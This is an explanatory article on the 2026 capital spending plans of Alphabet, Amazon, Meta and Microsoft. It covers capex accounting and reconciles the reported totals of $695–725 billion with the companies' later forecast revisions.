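# Big Tech's $725 billion capital spending plan for 2026

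## What is capital expenditure, and how does it show up in a company's accounts?

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets that last more than a year, such as land, buildings and machines. Wages and electricity bills are operating expenses, which the company deducts from profit straight away. In late April 2026, the American technology companies Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave capex plans for the year that totalled about $725 billion, according to the Financial Times. Most of the planned spending is for data centres and AI computing equipment. A data centre is a building that houses servers, the computers that store data and run programs for users elsewhere. *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026) lists data centres, servers and power systems among the assets this capex buys.

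### What the four companies use data centres for

Companies that run very large data centres around the world are called hyperscalers. Three of these four rent computing to other businesses and also use a lot of it themselves, while Meta mainly uses its computing for its own products.

Microsoft sells software such as Windows and Office. It also rents out computing through Azure, a cloud computing service that lets customers run their programs over the internet on Microsoft's machines instead of buying their own. Microsoft charges for cloud services by subscription or by usage, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that US companies file with the securities regulator. The same servers run Microsoft's own products, including its AI assistant Copilot. On an earnings call in April, Microsoft (2026) said it divides new capacity among Azure, its own applications, research and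 the replacement of old servers.

In 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for 18% of the company's sales and 57% of its operating income, which is profit from ordinary business before interest and tax (Amazon, 2026). Amazon's capex pays for warehouses and other retail equipment as well as computing.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, splits Google into two segments in *ITEM 1. BUSINESS*, the opening part of its annual report for 2025. Google Services covers Search, YouTube, Android, Maps and advertising, and Google Cloud sells computing and software to businesses. Alphabet's finance chief has said that a single AI infrastructure supports both segments, as well as the company's Gemini AI models, its Google DeepMind laboratory and its Waymo driverless cars.

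Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It uses its data centres mainly to run those apps, to choose which posts and advertisements each person sees, and to develop AI models. Advertising brought in 98% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2025, according to Meta (2026). Meta therefore has to recover the cost of a new server mostly by selling more advertising or selling it at a higher price, and an outsider cannot match the server to any one customer's payments. Outsiders have the same difficulty with the machines that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft keep for their own products.

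### One purchase of servers

Suppose a company pays $12 billion for servers it expects to use for six years. Two of its financial statements record the purchase differently.

The cash flow statement tracks money coming in and going out. Its first main total is operating cash flow, which is roughly what customers pay minus what the company pays staff, suppliers and tax authorities, before capex. Subtracting capex gives free cash flow, the money left over for dividends, debt repayment or savings. The server purchase reduces this year's free cash flow by the full $12 billion and doesn't affect it in the next five years.

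The income statement measures profit, and here the purchase is not yet a cost at all. On the day of the sale the company has $12 billion less in cash and $12 billion more in equipment, so it is no poorer. The cost enters later, as the equipment ages. Depreciation is the yearly share of an asset's cost that the company charges against profit, and the number of years over which it spreads the cost is the asset's useful life. Microsoft uses the straight-line method, which means equal yearly amounts:

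depreciation per year = cost ÷ useful life = $12 billion ÷ 6 = $2 billion

Profit is $2 billion lower this year and in each of the next five. By the end of year six, both statements have recorded the same $12 billion. The two methods differ only in timing, but that difference is very large over a few years of heavy buying.

Managers estimate an asset's useful life. Depreciation on the same servers would be $3 billion a year over a four-year life and $1.5 billion a year over an eight-year life. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, Microsoft used two to six years for servers and network equipment and five to 15 years for buildings. It does not depreciate land. Servers, chips and similar equipment are called short-lived assets and are usually given lives of about five or six years, but investors disagree about whether AI servers stay useful for that long. If equipment loses its value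 early, the company has to deduct much or all of the remaining cost from profit at once.

Cash does not always leave at once, because large buyers often take delivery before they pay. At the end of June 2025, Microsoft still owed $6.9 billion for property and equipment it had bought. Construction also delays the effect on profit, because depreciation starts only when a building is ready for use.

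In the year to June 2025, Microsoft paid $64.6 billion for property and equipment and recorded $22.0 billion of depreciation as an expense. The $42.6 billion difference, apart from any spending on land, which isn't depreciated, added to the costs that will be deducted from profits in later years.

### Why profit can rise while free cash flow collapses

The gap between the two measures closes by itself after a single purchase, but it widens if purchases grow every year. For example, suppose a company has $20 billion of operating cash flow and, with no old equipment and no taxes, the same amount of profit. It buys $12 billion of servers in the first year, $24 billion in the second and $48 billion in the third. Each $12 billion of servers brings in an extra $3 billion a year after running costs, starting in the year of purchase.

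| $ billion | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 0 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Operating cash flow | 20 | 23 | 29 | 41 |
| Depreciation | 0 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Profit | 20 | 21 | 23 | 27 |
| Free cash flow | 20 | 11 | 5 | −7 |

Profit is up by 35% and free cash flow has fallen below zero, and both figures are correct. In every column, profit plus depreciation equals operating cash flow. Real cash flow statements work in much the same way. Accountants start from net income (profit after everything, including tax) and add depreciation back, because no cash leaves the company when it records that charge. Operating cash flow therefore leaves out the cost of buying the servers.

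The figures in the table could belong to a healthy company or one in trouble. Each $12 billion of servers brings in $18 billion over six years, so on these assumptions the purchases pay off, and if the company stopped buying in year 4, its free cash flow would jump to $41 billion. But if the customers for the new servers left in year 4 instead, operating cash flow would drop back to $20 billion, the $14 billion of depreciation would continue, and profit would fall to $6 billion. Low free cash flow during a build-up is compatible with either outcome, and so are healthy profits, because most of the cost of the servers has yet to be deducted from them.

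Amazon went through a mild version of this between 2024 and 2025. Its net income rose from $59.2 billion to $77.7 billion, while its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion to $11.2 billion. Operating cash flow grew by $23.6 billion, but spending on property and equipment grew by $50.7 billion. Part of the contrast is unrelated to depreciation, because net income includes gains on investments in other companies. Operating income, which excludes those gains, rose less, by 17%. Amazon's capital intensity (capex divided by revenue) went from 12% to 18%.

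Amazon reports these cash figures for the trailing twelve months, which is the sum of the last four reported quarters. Its net income for the four quarters of 2025 was $17.1 billion, $18.2 billion, $21.2 billion and $21.2 billion, which adds up to the $77.7 billion. Each new quarter replaces the oldest one in the sum. This smooths out large seasonal swings, such as a retailer's holiday peak, but a sudden change takes a full year to show up completely.

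### Renting instead of buying

Companies also lease data centres from developers, and accounting rules divide these leases into two kinds. A company treats a finance lease much like a purchase, recording the building as an asset and a matching debt to the landlord. It treats an operating lease as rent, which is not counted as capex and reduces operating cash flow when paid.

The four companies' capex figures are not directly comparable because they do not all count finance leases the same way. If Microsoft took out a 15-year finance lease on a data centre worth $1 billion, it would record the full $1 billion in capex in the quarter when the lease began, though it would have paid almost nothing by then. Meta would include only the principal, the part of each payment that reduces the debt, which would average about $67 million a year.

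Companies also define free cash flow differently. Amazon and Microsoft both start with operating cash flow. Amazon subtracts purchases of property and equipment, net of sale proceeds and incentives, while Microsoft subtracts the cash it paid for property and equipment. Meta also subtracts principal payments on finance leases, which the other two do not. This lowered its free cash flow in the first quarter of 2025 from $11.1 billion to $10.3 billion. The difference is small for Meta, but a company that leases on a large scale can report much higher capex than the cash it has paid out. In the year to June 2025, Microsoft took on $20.5 billion of assets through finance leases, on top of the $64.6 billion it paid in cash.

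The useful life a company chooses for an asset can determine whether a lease is a finance lease or an operating lease. Under one of several tests in US rules, a lease is a finance lease if it covers the major part of the asset's remaining life, which companies commonly read as 75% or more. A 15-year lease covers all of a building's life if that life is 15 years, but only 60% if it is 25. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was extending the useful life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years. More of its future data centre leases will therefore be operating leases, which its capex excludes, so its reported capex could fall even though the company did not change its investment plans.

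### Backlog and guidance

Backlog, formally called remaining performance obligations, is the value of signed contracts that the company has not yet counted as revenue. If a customer signs up for $5 billion of computing over five years, the backlog rises by $5 billion that day, then shrinks as the company delivers the service and records the revenue.

Companies that rent out computing point to backlog as evidence that demand for new data centres already exists. It is decent evidence, but it can overstate demand, because customers who have signed contracts may run short of money or ask for new terms. Microsoft takes potential renegotiation into account when it estimates the figure. Backlog can also understate demand, because it leaves out customers who pay for what they use without committing to an amount in advance. It also doesn't measure the return on machines that a company keeps for its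 own use, as Meta does with most of its machines.

Guidance is a company's published forecast of its spending or results. Managers usually give it alongside quarterly results, as a range or a rounded figure. It isn't binding, and they can revise it three months later. Amazon warns in its guidance that its results are "inherently unpredictable" and that factors such as exchange rates, energy prices and the supply of memory chips could affect them. Each company also uses its own definition of capex in its forecast, so a total for several companies combines figures that measure slightly different things.

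### Whose 2026?

A fiscal year is the twelve-month period covered by a company's annual accounts. For Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, it matches the calendar year. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly filing, covers a first quarter that ends on 31 March. Microsoft's fiscal year ends on 30 June and is named for the year in which it ends, so its fiscal 2026 ran from July 2025 to June 2026.

| Calendar period | Microsoft's name for it | Name at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta |
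|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | Third quarter, fiscal 2026 | First quarter, 2026 |
| April–June 2026 | Fourth quarter, fiscal 2026 | Second quarter, 2026 |
| July–September 2026 | First quarter, fiscal 2027 | Third quarter, 2026 |
| October–December 2026 | Second quarter, fiscal 2027 | Fourth quarter, 2026 |

Microsoft's audited annual accounts run from July to June, but the capex forecast it gave in April covers calendar 2026, the same period as the other three companies' forecasts. When spending is growing quickly, that six-month difference can change an annual total by tens of billions of dollars.

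## How was the figure of $725 billion put together?

All four companies reported first-quarter results on 29 April 2026, and the Financial Times added up what each expected to spend over the calendar year. *Google outpaces rivals as Big Tech’s AI spending plans rise to $725bn* (2026), the Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times article, puts the total at $725 billion, 77% more than a record $410 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) repeats both numbers and credits the Financial Times with compiling them. No company announced the $725 billion total, and the four forecasts behind it differ in what they count and how precise they are.

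### What each company forecast

| Company | 2026 forecast before 29 April | 2026 forecast on 29 April | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $200 billion | about $200 billion | No change |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $180–190 billion | Investment related to its purchase of Intersect |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $125–145 billion | Higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, extra data centre costs for future capacity |
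| Microsoft | None for the calendar year | about $190 billion | Stronger demand; the figure includes about $25 billion for higher component prices |

Alphabet's $5 billion increase came from its acquisition of Intersect, a developer of energy and data centre projects, which it completed in March. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said the company was raising the range "to now include investment related to the acquisition". She gave no other reason for the change. The $5 billion is probably for construction that Intersect had planned, not the price of the company, since cash flow statements normally list acquisitions separately from property and equipment. If so, Alphabet's planned spending on its existing business was about the same in April as in February. Ashkenazi also said capex would "significantly increase" again in 2027, but gave no number.

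Meta raised both ends of its range by $10 billion. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that most of the increase was due to component costs, particularly memory chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026). Much of the extra money would therefore buy the same equipment at a higher price. Meta left its forecast of total expenses for the year unchanged at $162–169 billion. Higher capital spending need not add much to this year's expenses, because most of the depreciation on the new equipment will come in later years.

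Microsoft's $190 billion was the surprise, as analysts had expected $152 billion on average, according to the Irish Times. Microsoft had recorded $31.9 billion of capex in the first quarter and forecast a little over $40 billion for the second, which left almost $120 billion for the second half of the year. Karl Keirstead, an analyst at the bank UBS, asked on the call whether the company could get enough components to spend that much. Finance chief Amy Hood replied that she felt "quite good" about it. She said much of the money would go on processors and storage, which Microsoft can install sooner than new buildings.

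In February, Amazon forecast $200 billion in capital spending for 2026, $50 billion more than analysts expected, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech’s ‘breathtaking’ $660bn spending spree reignites AI bubble fears* (2026), another reprint from the Financial Times. Amazon kept the same forecast in April.

So only Alphabet and Meta raised an existing forecast on 29 April, by $15 billion between them.

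### The sum

The $725 billion uses the upper end of each range. In the order Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, the calculation in billions of dollars is:

200 + 190 + 145 + 190 = 725

The lower ends give:

200 + 180 + 125 + 190 = 695

Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a blog post that compares the four companies' capex each quarter, gives the full range of $695–725 billion. Bloomberg wrote "as much as $725 billion", which is also accurate. Goldman (2026), in *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year*, wrote more cautiously that spending could exceed $700 billion. The Financial Times presented $725 billion, without a qualifier, as what the companies expected to spend.

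This also makes the growth rate look a little higher. The 77% compares the top of the forecast range with the $410 billion that the companies had already spent. The midpoint of the forecasts, $710 billion, would be an increase of 73%, and the lower end would be an increase of 70%.

The $30 billion gap between the two totals understates the uncertainty. All of it comes from Alphabet and Meta, because Amazon and Microsoft each gave a single rounded number. Those two numbers make up $390 billion of the $725 billion, so if they were off by 5%, the total would rise or fall by almost $20 billion. Spending could also exceed the upper end of a range. In July Alphabet raised its forecast again, to as much as $205 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants’ $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry*.

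### Why the total was higher than in February

The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* (2026) compares the April total with a February estimate of $610 billion, in a sentence that credits the Financial Times. But the newspaper's own February total was $660 billion. The $610 billion came from Bloomberg data, and The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI* (2026) divides it into $200 billion for Amazon, $180 billion for Alphabet, $125 billion for Meta and $105 billion for Microsoft. Axios (2026) published the same total and described it as the midrange of company guidance.

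Several other totals appeared within days of each other in February. All the forecasters had the same guidance from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which adds up to $520 billion at the upper end, but they had to estimate Microsoft's spending themselves.

| Published in February by | Total for 2026, $ billion | Microsoft's part, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, from Bloomberg data | 610 | 105 |
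| Angelo, in Fortune | more than 630 | more than 110 (implied) |
| Data Center Richness | up to 630 | 110–120 |
| Bloomberg | about 650 | about 130 (implied) |
| Financial Times | 660 | about 140 (implied) |

The implied figures for Microsoft are each source's total minus $520 billion. Angelo and the Financial Times both quoted the upper ends of the ranges for Alphabet and Meta, so the subtraction is fairly reliable for their totals. It is less reliable for the $650 billion in Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026), which may have used midpoints. If it did, its figure for Microsoft would be about $145 billion. Data Center Richness (2026), a newsletter about the data centre industry, stated its range for Microsoft directly.

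The Financial Times's total rose by $65 billion between February and April. Alphabet and Meta account for $15 billion of the rise at the upper ends of their forecasts, and Amazon for none, so about $50 billion must come from Microsoft. This is an inference, because neither article breaks its total down completely, but it is consistent with Platformonomics's estimate, made before April, that Microsoft would spend $140 billion or more.

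Microsoft had given no calendar-year forecast in February, so the $50 billion is the amount by which its first forecast exceeded an outside estimate. The company may have planned to spend much of that money all along, rather than adding it to its plans in those three months.

Starting from $610 billion, the increase is $115 billion, and it has three sources:

| Source of the increase, $ billion | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
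|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company raised its guidance | 5 | 10 | – | 15 |
| Upper end replaced the midpoint | 5 | 10 | – | 15 |
| Microsoft's forecast replaced analysts' estimate | – | – | 85 | 85 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | 85 | 115 |

Part of the $85 billion comes from a change in the period covered. *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (Buchbinder, 2026) gives the same $105 billion for Microsoft and identifies it as the median forecast for the fiscal year ending in June 2026. The $610 billion total therefore uses a year for Microsoft that ended six months before the other companies' years.

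The $105 billion probably also left out finance leases and counted only cash purchases. Platformonomics calculated that Microsoft's capex fell by 15% in the March quarter, which puts the December quarter at about $37.5 billion. Adding the $31.9 billion for March and the forecast of at least $40 billion for June gives about $109 billion in nine months. That total includes finance leases, so a twelve-month figure of $105 billion is too low to include them too, unless analysts expected spending to collapse in early 2026.

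The $610 billion is therefore a poor starting point for measuring how much the companies raised their plans. Comparing it with $725 billion gives an increase of 19% in under three months, whereas the two companies that changed an existing forecast raised the combined upper end of their forecasts by about 5%. Alphabet's part of that increase came with an acquisition.

### Four definitions of capex

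The April forecasts also inherit the companies' different definitions of capex. Their first-quarter results show what each of them counts.

| Company | Capex, first quarter of 2026, $ billion | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 43.2 | Cash paid for property and equipment, minus sale proceeds and incentives |
| Alphabet | 35.7 | Cash paid for property and equipment |
| Meta | 19.8 | Cash paid for property and equipment, plus principal payments on finance leases |
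| Microsoft | 31.9 | Property and equipment received, plus the full value of new finance leases |

Alphabet's definition follows from its reported free cash flow, which is exactly its operating cash flow of $45.8 billion minus $35.7 billion. Lease payments made up only $0.8 billion of Meta's $19.8 billion.

Microsoft's capex for the quarter was $1 billion more than the $30.9 billion it paid in cash for property and equipment. The capex figure included $4.7 billion of new finance leases. Without them, capex was $27.2 billion. Because of timing, Microsoft's cash payments exceeded the value of the assets it received by $3.7 billion, which offset most of the difference from the leases. The two amounts will not always be so close.

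Sources give three figures for Amazon's spending in the same three months. Its cash flow statement shows $44.2 billion of purchases of property and equipment. Amazon subtracts about $1 billion of sale proceeds and incentives to reach $43.2 billion, which MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) labels "cash CapEx". Shelf Awareness' *Amazon's First Quarter* (2026) also gives $43.2 billion, citing the Wall Street Journal. Platformonomics adds $1.6 billion of equipment acquired through finance leases to the $44.2 billion, for a total of $45.8 billion.

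All three are correct, and the choice among them explains why published totals for the quarter differ slightly. With $43.2 billion for Amazon, the four companies' total is $130.6 billion, close to the $130 billion that The Decoder reported in April. With $45.8 billion, it is $133.2 billion, which matches the "over $133 billion" in Platformonomics.

A difference of $2.6 billion in one quarter is minor, but the gap is larger if we count Amazon's equipment when it arrives, as Microsoft does. Amazon disclosed that the property and equipment it had received but not yet paid for grew by $9.9 billion during the quarter. Adding that and the finance leases to its purchases gives $55.7 billion, 29% more than the $43.2 billion it presented to investors. Amazon's $200 billion forecast appears to follow its usual cash measure. If its unpaid bills keep growing, Amazon could receive well over $200 billion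 of property and equipment in 2026 and still meet the forecast.

### How much the companies spent in 2025

The growth rate also depends on the figure for 2025, and published totals for that year range from about $360 billion to $416 billion.

| Source | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total for 2025, $ billion | Rise to $725 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platformonomics | 134.7 | 91.5 | 72.2 | 118 | 416.4 | 74% |
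| Financial Times | – | – | – | – | 410 | 77% |
| Data Center Richness | 125 | 91 | 72 | 90 | 388 | 87% |
| The Decoder | 132 | 92 | 71 | 65 | 360 | 101% |

The gap between $410 billion and $416 billion almost certainly comes from Amazon again. We can calculate its capital spending for calendar 2025 on all three measures from its quarterly and trailing-twelve-month figures. It was $128.3 billion after proceeds and incentives, $131.8 billion in purchases, and $134.7 billion with finance leases included. Fortune (2026) gives the first as $128 billion, The Decoder gives the second as $132 billion, and Platformonomics gives the third. Replacing $134.7 billion with $128.3 billion in Platformonomics' total lowers it to $410.0 billion, which matches the Financial Times figure.

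Data Center Richness gives a total of $388 billion, but its four company figures add up to $378 billion.

The Decoder's total is lower mostly because of its figure for Microsoft. That figure, $65 billion, matches the $64.6 billion that Microsoft paid in cash for property and equipment in the year to June 2025. Platformonomics' figure of $118 billion covers calendar 2025 and includes finance leases. Finance leases in the earlier period explain about $20 billion of the roughly $53 billion difference. Most of the rest is because Platformonomics' period ends six months later and spending was rising quickly.

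In February, this low base did little harm to The Decoder's growth rate for Microsoft. The comparison was between $65 billion for one fiscal year and $105 billion for the next, probably both in cash, and the increase came out at 61.5%. In April the publication replaced the $105 billion with Microsoft's new calendar-year forecast but left the $65 billion in place:

190 ÷ 65 = 2.92, an increase of 192%

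With Platformonomics' figure for calendar 2025, the result is very different:

190 ÷ 118 = 1.61, an increase of 61%

The second calculation is the right one for comparing the two calendar years. It happens to give nearly the same percentage as the February comparison. The 192% figure compares cash purchases in the year that ended in June 2025 with spending, including leases, in the year that ends in December 2026. The April article gives both versions of the growth in the total, 77% in its text and 101% in its table.

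The lower base also appears in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (6 February 2026), which cites Bloomberg's calculation of about $650 billion for 2026, up from $359 billion in 2025. That is a rise of 81%. On the same day, the Financial Times reported a larger total for 2026, $660 billion, but a smaller rise of 60%. Estimates for 2024 also differ. The Financial Times gives $245 billion for the four companies, while Goldman gives just over $200 billion.

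For 2025, $410 billion and $416 billion are the better figures. Both appear to use calendar years and Microsoft's own definition of capex, so they measure nearly the same thing as the 2026 forecasts. On that basis, planned growth was between 67% (the low forecast against the high 2025 figure) and 77% (the high forecast against the low 2025 figure).

### Why "AI spending" is a loose label

The Decoder's April article describes the $725 billion as money the companies plan to spend on AI. Bloomberg's wording, capital expenditures "primarily on AI data center equipment", is closer to what the companies forecast. None of the four separated AI from other spending in its 2026 forecast.

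The label fits Amazon least well. Fortune lists robots, semiconductors and satellites alongside AI as targets of the $200 billion. Over the past ten years, AWS accounted for an average of 44% of Amazon's capex, according to Platformonomics, and the rest went to warehouses and other parts of the company. AWS's share has risen steeply, to $41.5 billion of the $45.8 billion spent in the first quarter, or 91%. The growth rates Platformonomics reports imply a share of about 78% in the quarter before. If the share for all of 2026 falls between those two, roughly $20 billion to $45 billion of Amazon's forecast is for businesses other than cloud. This estimate is rough because two quarters are a small sample and warehouse construction may vary with the time of year.

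Not all cloud spending is for AI either. AWS also stores files and runs ordinary websites and databases. Microsoft said in April that customers were using more of both its AI and non-AI services. Alphabet said the overwhelming majority of its first-quarter capex went on technical infrastructure to support AI opportunities across the company, but Search and YouTube run on that infrastructure too. Meta uses AI to help run its apps, so even its own engineers might struggle to separate the servers used for AI from those used for Instagram.

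The total also excludes some of the companies' spending on AI, such as researchers' salaries, electricity and anything held under an operating lease. Amazon took on $6.2 billion of assets through operating leases in the first quarter, about four times as much as through finance leases, but it doesn't disclose how much of that was data centres rather than warehouses or offices.

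## Did the companies keep to their April plans?

Together, the four companies were on course to spend more than they had planned in April. In late October they forecast a combined $720–740 billion for 2026, up from $695–725 billion in April. The underlying increase was larger, because in July Microsoft changed an accounting assumption, which lowered its forecast by about $15 billion without changing its investment plans. Without that change, the October total would be about $735–755 billion.

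### Spending from January to September

The table uses the quarterly figures from Platformonomics, which adds finance leases to Amazon's purchases and otherwise follows each company's own definition of capex.

| Capex in 2026, $ billion | January–March | April–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 45.8 | 54.8 | 78.7 | 179.3 |
| Alphabet | 35.7 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 132.0 |
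| Meta | 19.8 | 31.1 | 34.9 | 85.8 |
| Microsoft | 31.9 | 41.0 | 45.2 | 118.1 |
| Total | 133.2 | 171.8 | 210.2 | 515.2 |

By the end of September, the companies had spent about $100 billion more than in the whole of 2025. Their third-quarter spending was 22% higher than in the second quarter and 84% higher than a year earlier.

These figures agree with what Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft told investors. Microsoft, for example, gave $41 billion for April to June on its July earnings call, including $5.6 billion of new finance leases. Amazon is again the exception, because its usual cash measure is narrower. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's October earnings call, gives $75.9 billion for the third quarter, $2.8 billion less than Platformonomics. The gap in the first quarter was almost the same.

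Amazon accounted for $24 billion of the $38 billion increase between the second and third quarters. Most of its increase seems to have come from outside its cloud business, AWS. Platformonomics puts AWS's capex at $48.6 billion in the second quarter and $51.1 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure may be a misprint, since the growth rate and the share of Amazon's total printed beside it both imply about $57 billion. Even if AWS spent $57 billion, capex at Amazon's other businesses rose from roughly $6 billion to more than $21 billion.

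### The July and October revisions

| 2026 forecast, $ billion | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Platformonomics gave a total of $735–750 billion in its July post, but the company forecasts listed there add up to $720–745 billion, the total it gave in its October post.

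Amazon made the largest increase. It raised its forecast by 10% in July, mainly because memory chips had become more expensive, and kept the new figure in October, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

Alphabet said it raised its 2026 spending plan by $15 billion in July primarily because of "an acceleration in the delivery of capacity to meet growing demand". Some of that money may therefore be money it would otherwise have spent in 2027. It's unclear from the statement whether Alphabet now plans to build more in total or only to build sooner.

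Meta did not raise the upper end of its capex range after April, but it raised the lower end by $5 billion in July and again in October. That month, Herrera (2026) wrote in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Meta's capex would "surge to as much as $145 billion", which was already the upper limit in April.

### Why Microsoft's forecast fell by $15 billion in July

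Amy Hood told analysts in July that Microsoft's investment expectations for calendar 2026 were unchanged, apart from the effect of extending the useful life of its buildings from 15 years to 25. The change turns many future finance leases into operating leases, which don't count as capex, but Microsoft still moves into the same buildings and pays the same rent. The forecast fell from $190 billion to about $175 billion, so Microsoft must have expected to reclassify about $15 billion of leases due to begin between July and December.

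Under the usual threshold of 75% of a building's life, leases of between about 11 and 19 years change category. Microsoft said the longer life reflected its operating history and how it expects to use the buildings. The new figure is not unusual, since Alphabet uses lives of seven to 40 years for its data centres.

Microsoft took on $4.7 billion of finance leases in the first quarter and $5.6 billion in the second. The $15 billion adjustment removes an average of $7.5 billion from each of the following two quarters, more than all the finance leases in either earlier quarter. Microsoft must therefore have been expecting much more leased space to open in the second half of the year.

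The change moves spending from capex into operating expenses, but Microsoft will pay the rent over the life of each lease, so Platformonomics's description of it as a $15 billion move is wrong about the timing. On 15-year leases worth $15 billion, the rent would be about $1 billion a year plus the landlord's financing costs and profit. The rent will reduce Microsoft's operating cash flow, and so its free cash flow. Under Microsoft's definition of free cash flow, principal payments on a finance lease would not have reduced it.

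The change also makes Microsoft's recent capex growth look slower. Its capex rose 10% from the second quarter to the third, but the third-quarter figure leaves out leases that would previously have been included. If half of the $15 billion fell in that quarter, capex under the old rules would have been nearly $53 billion, an increase of 29%. The even split is a guess, because Microsoft has given only a combined estimate for the two quarters. The effect in the third quarter was probably smaller, because some expected capacity did not arrive.

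### The further cut in October

Microsoft had forecast capex of more than $50 billion for July to September, after allowing for the lease change. It reported $45.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Hood then lowered the forecast for the year to about $170 billion and attributed the shortfall partly to other companies delivering capacity late (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

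The cut for the year is about the same size as the shortfall in the quarter, which suggests Microsoft does not expect to catch up before January. 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Business Insider, says some contracts for AI computing capacity moved into the first half of 2027.

Renting computing from a supplier affects capex only if the contract counts as a finance lease or a purchase, so at least some of the delayed contracts probably counted as one or the other. Another Chinese report, 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), quotes Microsoft as saying that finance leases made up a smaller share of capex in the quarter, which is consistent with this. The new useful life would also have lowered that share, and the two effects can't be separated using the published figures.

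A company that wanted to spend less could also blame late deliveries. Hood said demand still exceeded supply, and Azure grew 48%, faster than the roughly 45% Microsoft had forecast, which supports her claim. But suppliers may not have caused the whole delay. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Microsoft asked for better networking equipment in capacity it was renting from IREN, a specialist AI cloud company, which moved the start of some of that service to January or February. IREN blamed supplier scheduling and a design revision by a customer it did not name.

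In early November Bloomberg and CNBC also reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with such suppliers. CNBC said Microsoft had not decided which of them to drop, and the company did not confirm the review. On current evidence, the spending has probably only been postponed, but part of it may never happen if Microsoft ends some of the contracts.

### The October total on April's basis

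Adding the reclassified leases back gives, in billions of dollars:

720 + 15 = 735 and 740 + 15 = 755

The result is approximate because the $15 billion is Microsoft's July estimate. It exceeds the April total by $40 billion at the lower end and $30 billion at the upper end.

| Change from April to October on April's basis, $ billion | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | +20 | +20 |
| Alphabet | +15 | +15 |
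| Meta | +10 | 0 |
| Microsoft | −5 | −5 |
| Total | +40 | +30 |

The companies together now plan to spend 77% to 84% more than they did in 2025, up from 67% to 77% in April. These percentages depend on which end of the planned range and which total for 2025 one uses. Only Microsoft reduced its plan, by less than 3%.

### What the last quarter would have to look like

The companies had spent about $515 billion by September and need another $205–225 billion between October and December to reach the October total. They spent $210 billion in the third quarter, so fourth-quarter spending would need to be between 2% lower and 7% higher. That looks easy after increases of 29% and 22% in the previous two quarters.

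The individual forecasts vary much more. The next table uses Amazon's usual cash measure because its $220 billion forecast is based on that measure. Amazon's nine-month figure is an estimate that assumes the gap between the two measures was as large in the second quarter as in the first and third.

| $ billion | Spent by September | Needed in October–December | Change from July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
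| Amazon | about 171 | about 49 | −35% |
| Alphabet | 132 | 63–73 | +23% to +42% |
| Meta | 86 | 49–59 | +41% to +70% |
| Microsoft | 118 | 52 | +15% |

On this measure the four companies need $213–233 billion, slightly more than in the simpler calculation.

To finish 2026 at $220 billion, Amazon would have to cut its spending by about a third. Its own accounts also suggest that it would need to cut. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September, so its capex in that period was $210.7 billion. To meet the $220 billion total, it can spend only $9.3 billion more in the fourth quarter than a year earlier. In the third quarter, its capex including finance leases rose by $42.6 billion from a year earlier.

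Amazon's payments could fall in the fourth quarter. It repeated the forecast on 29 October, four weeks into the quarter, when it should have had a good idea of which bills were due. Cash payments are also uneven. Amazon's unpaid bills for equipment grew by almost $10 billion in the first quarter, and it may have paid some of them over the summer. But if its payments stay at the third-quarter level, it will spend about $247 billion for the year.

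Alphabet and Meta, by contrast, must increase their spending faster than they have recently. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, also calculates that Alphabet needs $63–73 billion. To reach even the lower end, it must add almost $12 billion to its quarterly spending, after increases of about $9 billion and $6 billion in the previous two quarters. Meta must add more than $14 billion, after increases of $11 billion and $4 billion. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) states that Meta's forecast includes principal payments on finance leases, but those were under $1 billion in the first quarter and are unlikely to close the gap. Microsoft's target is more ordinary and matches its forecast of more than $50 billion for the quarter.

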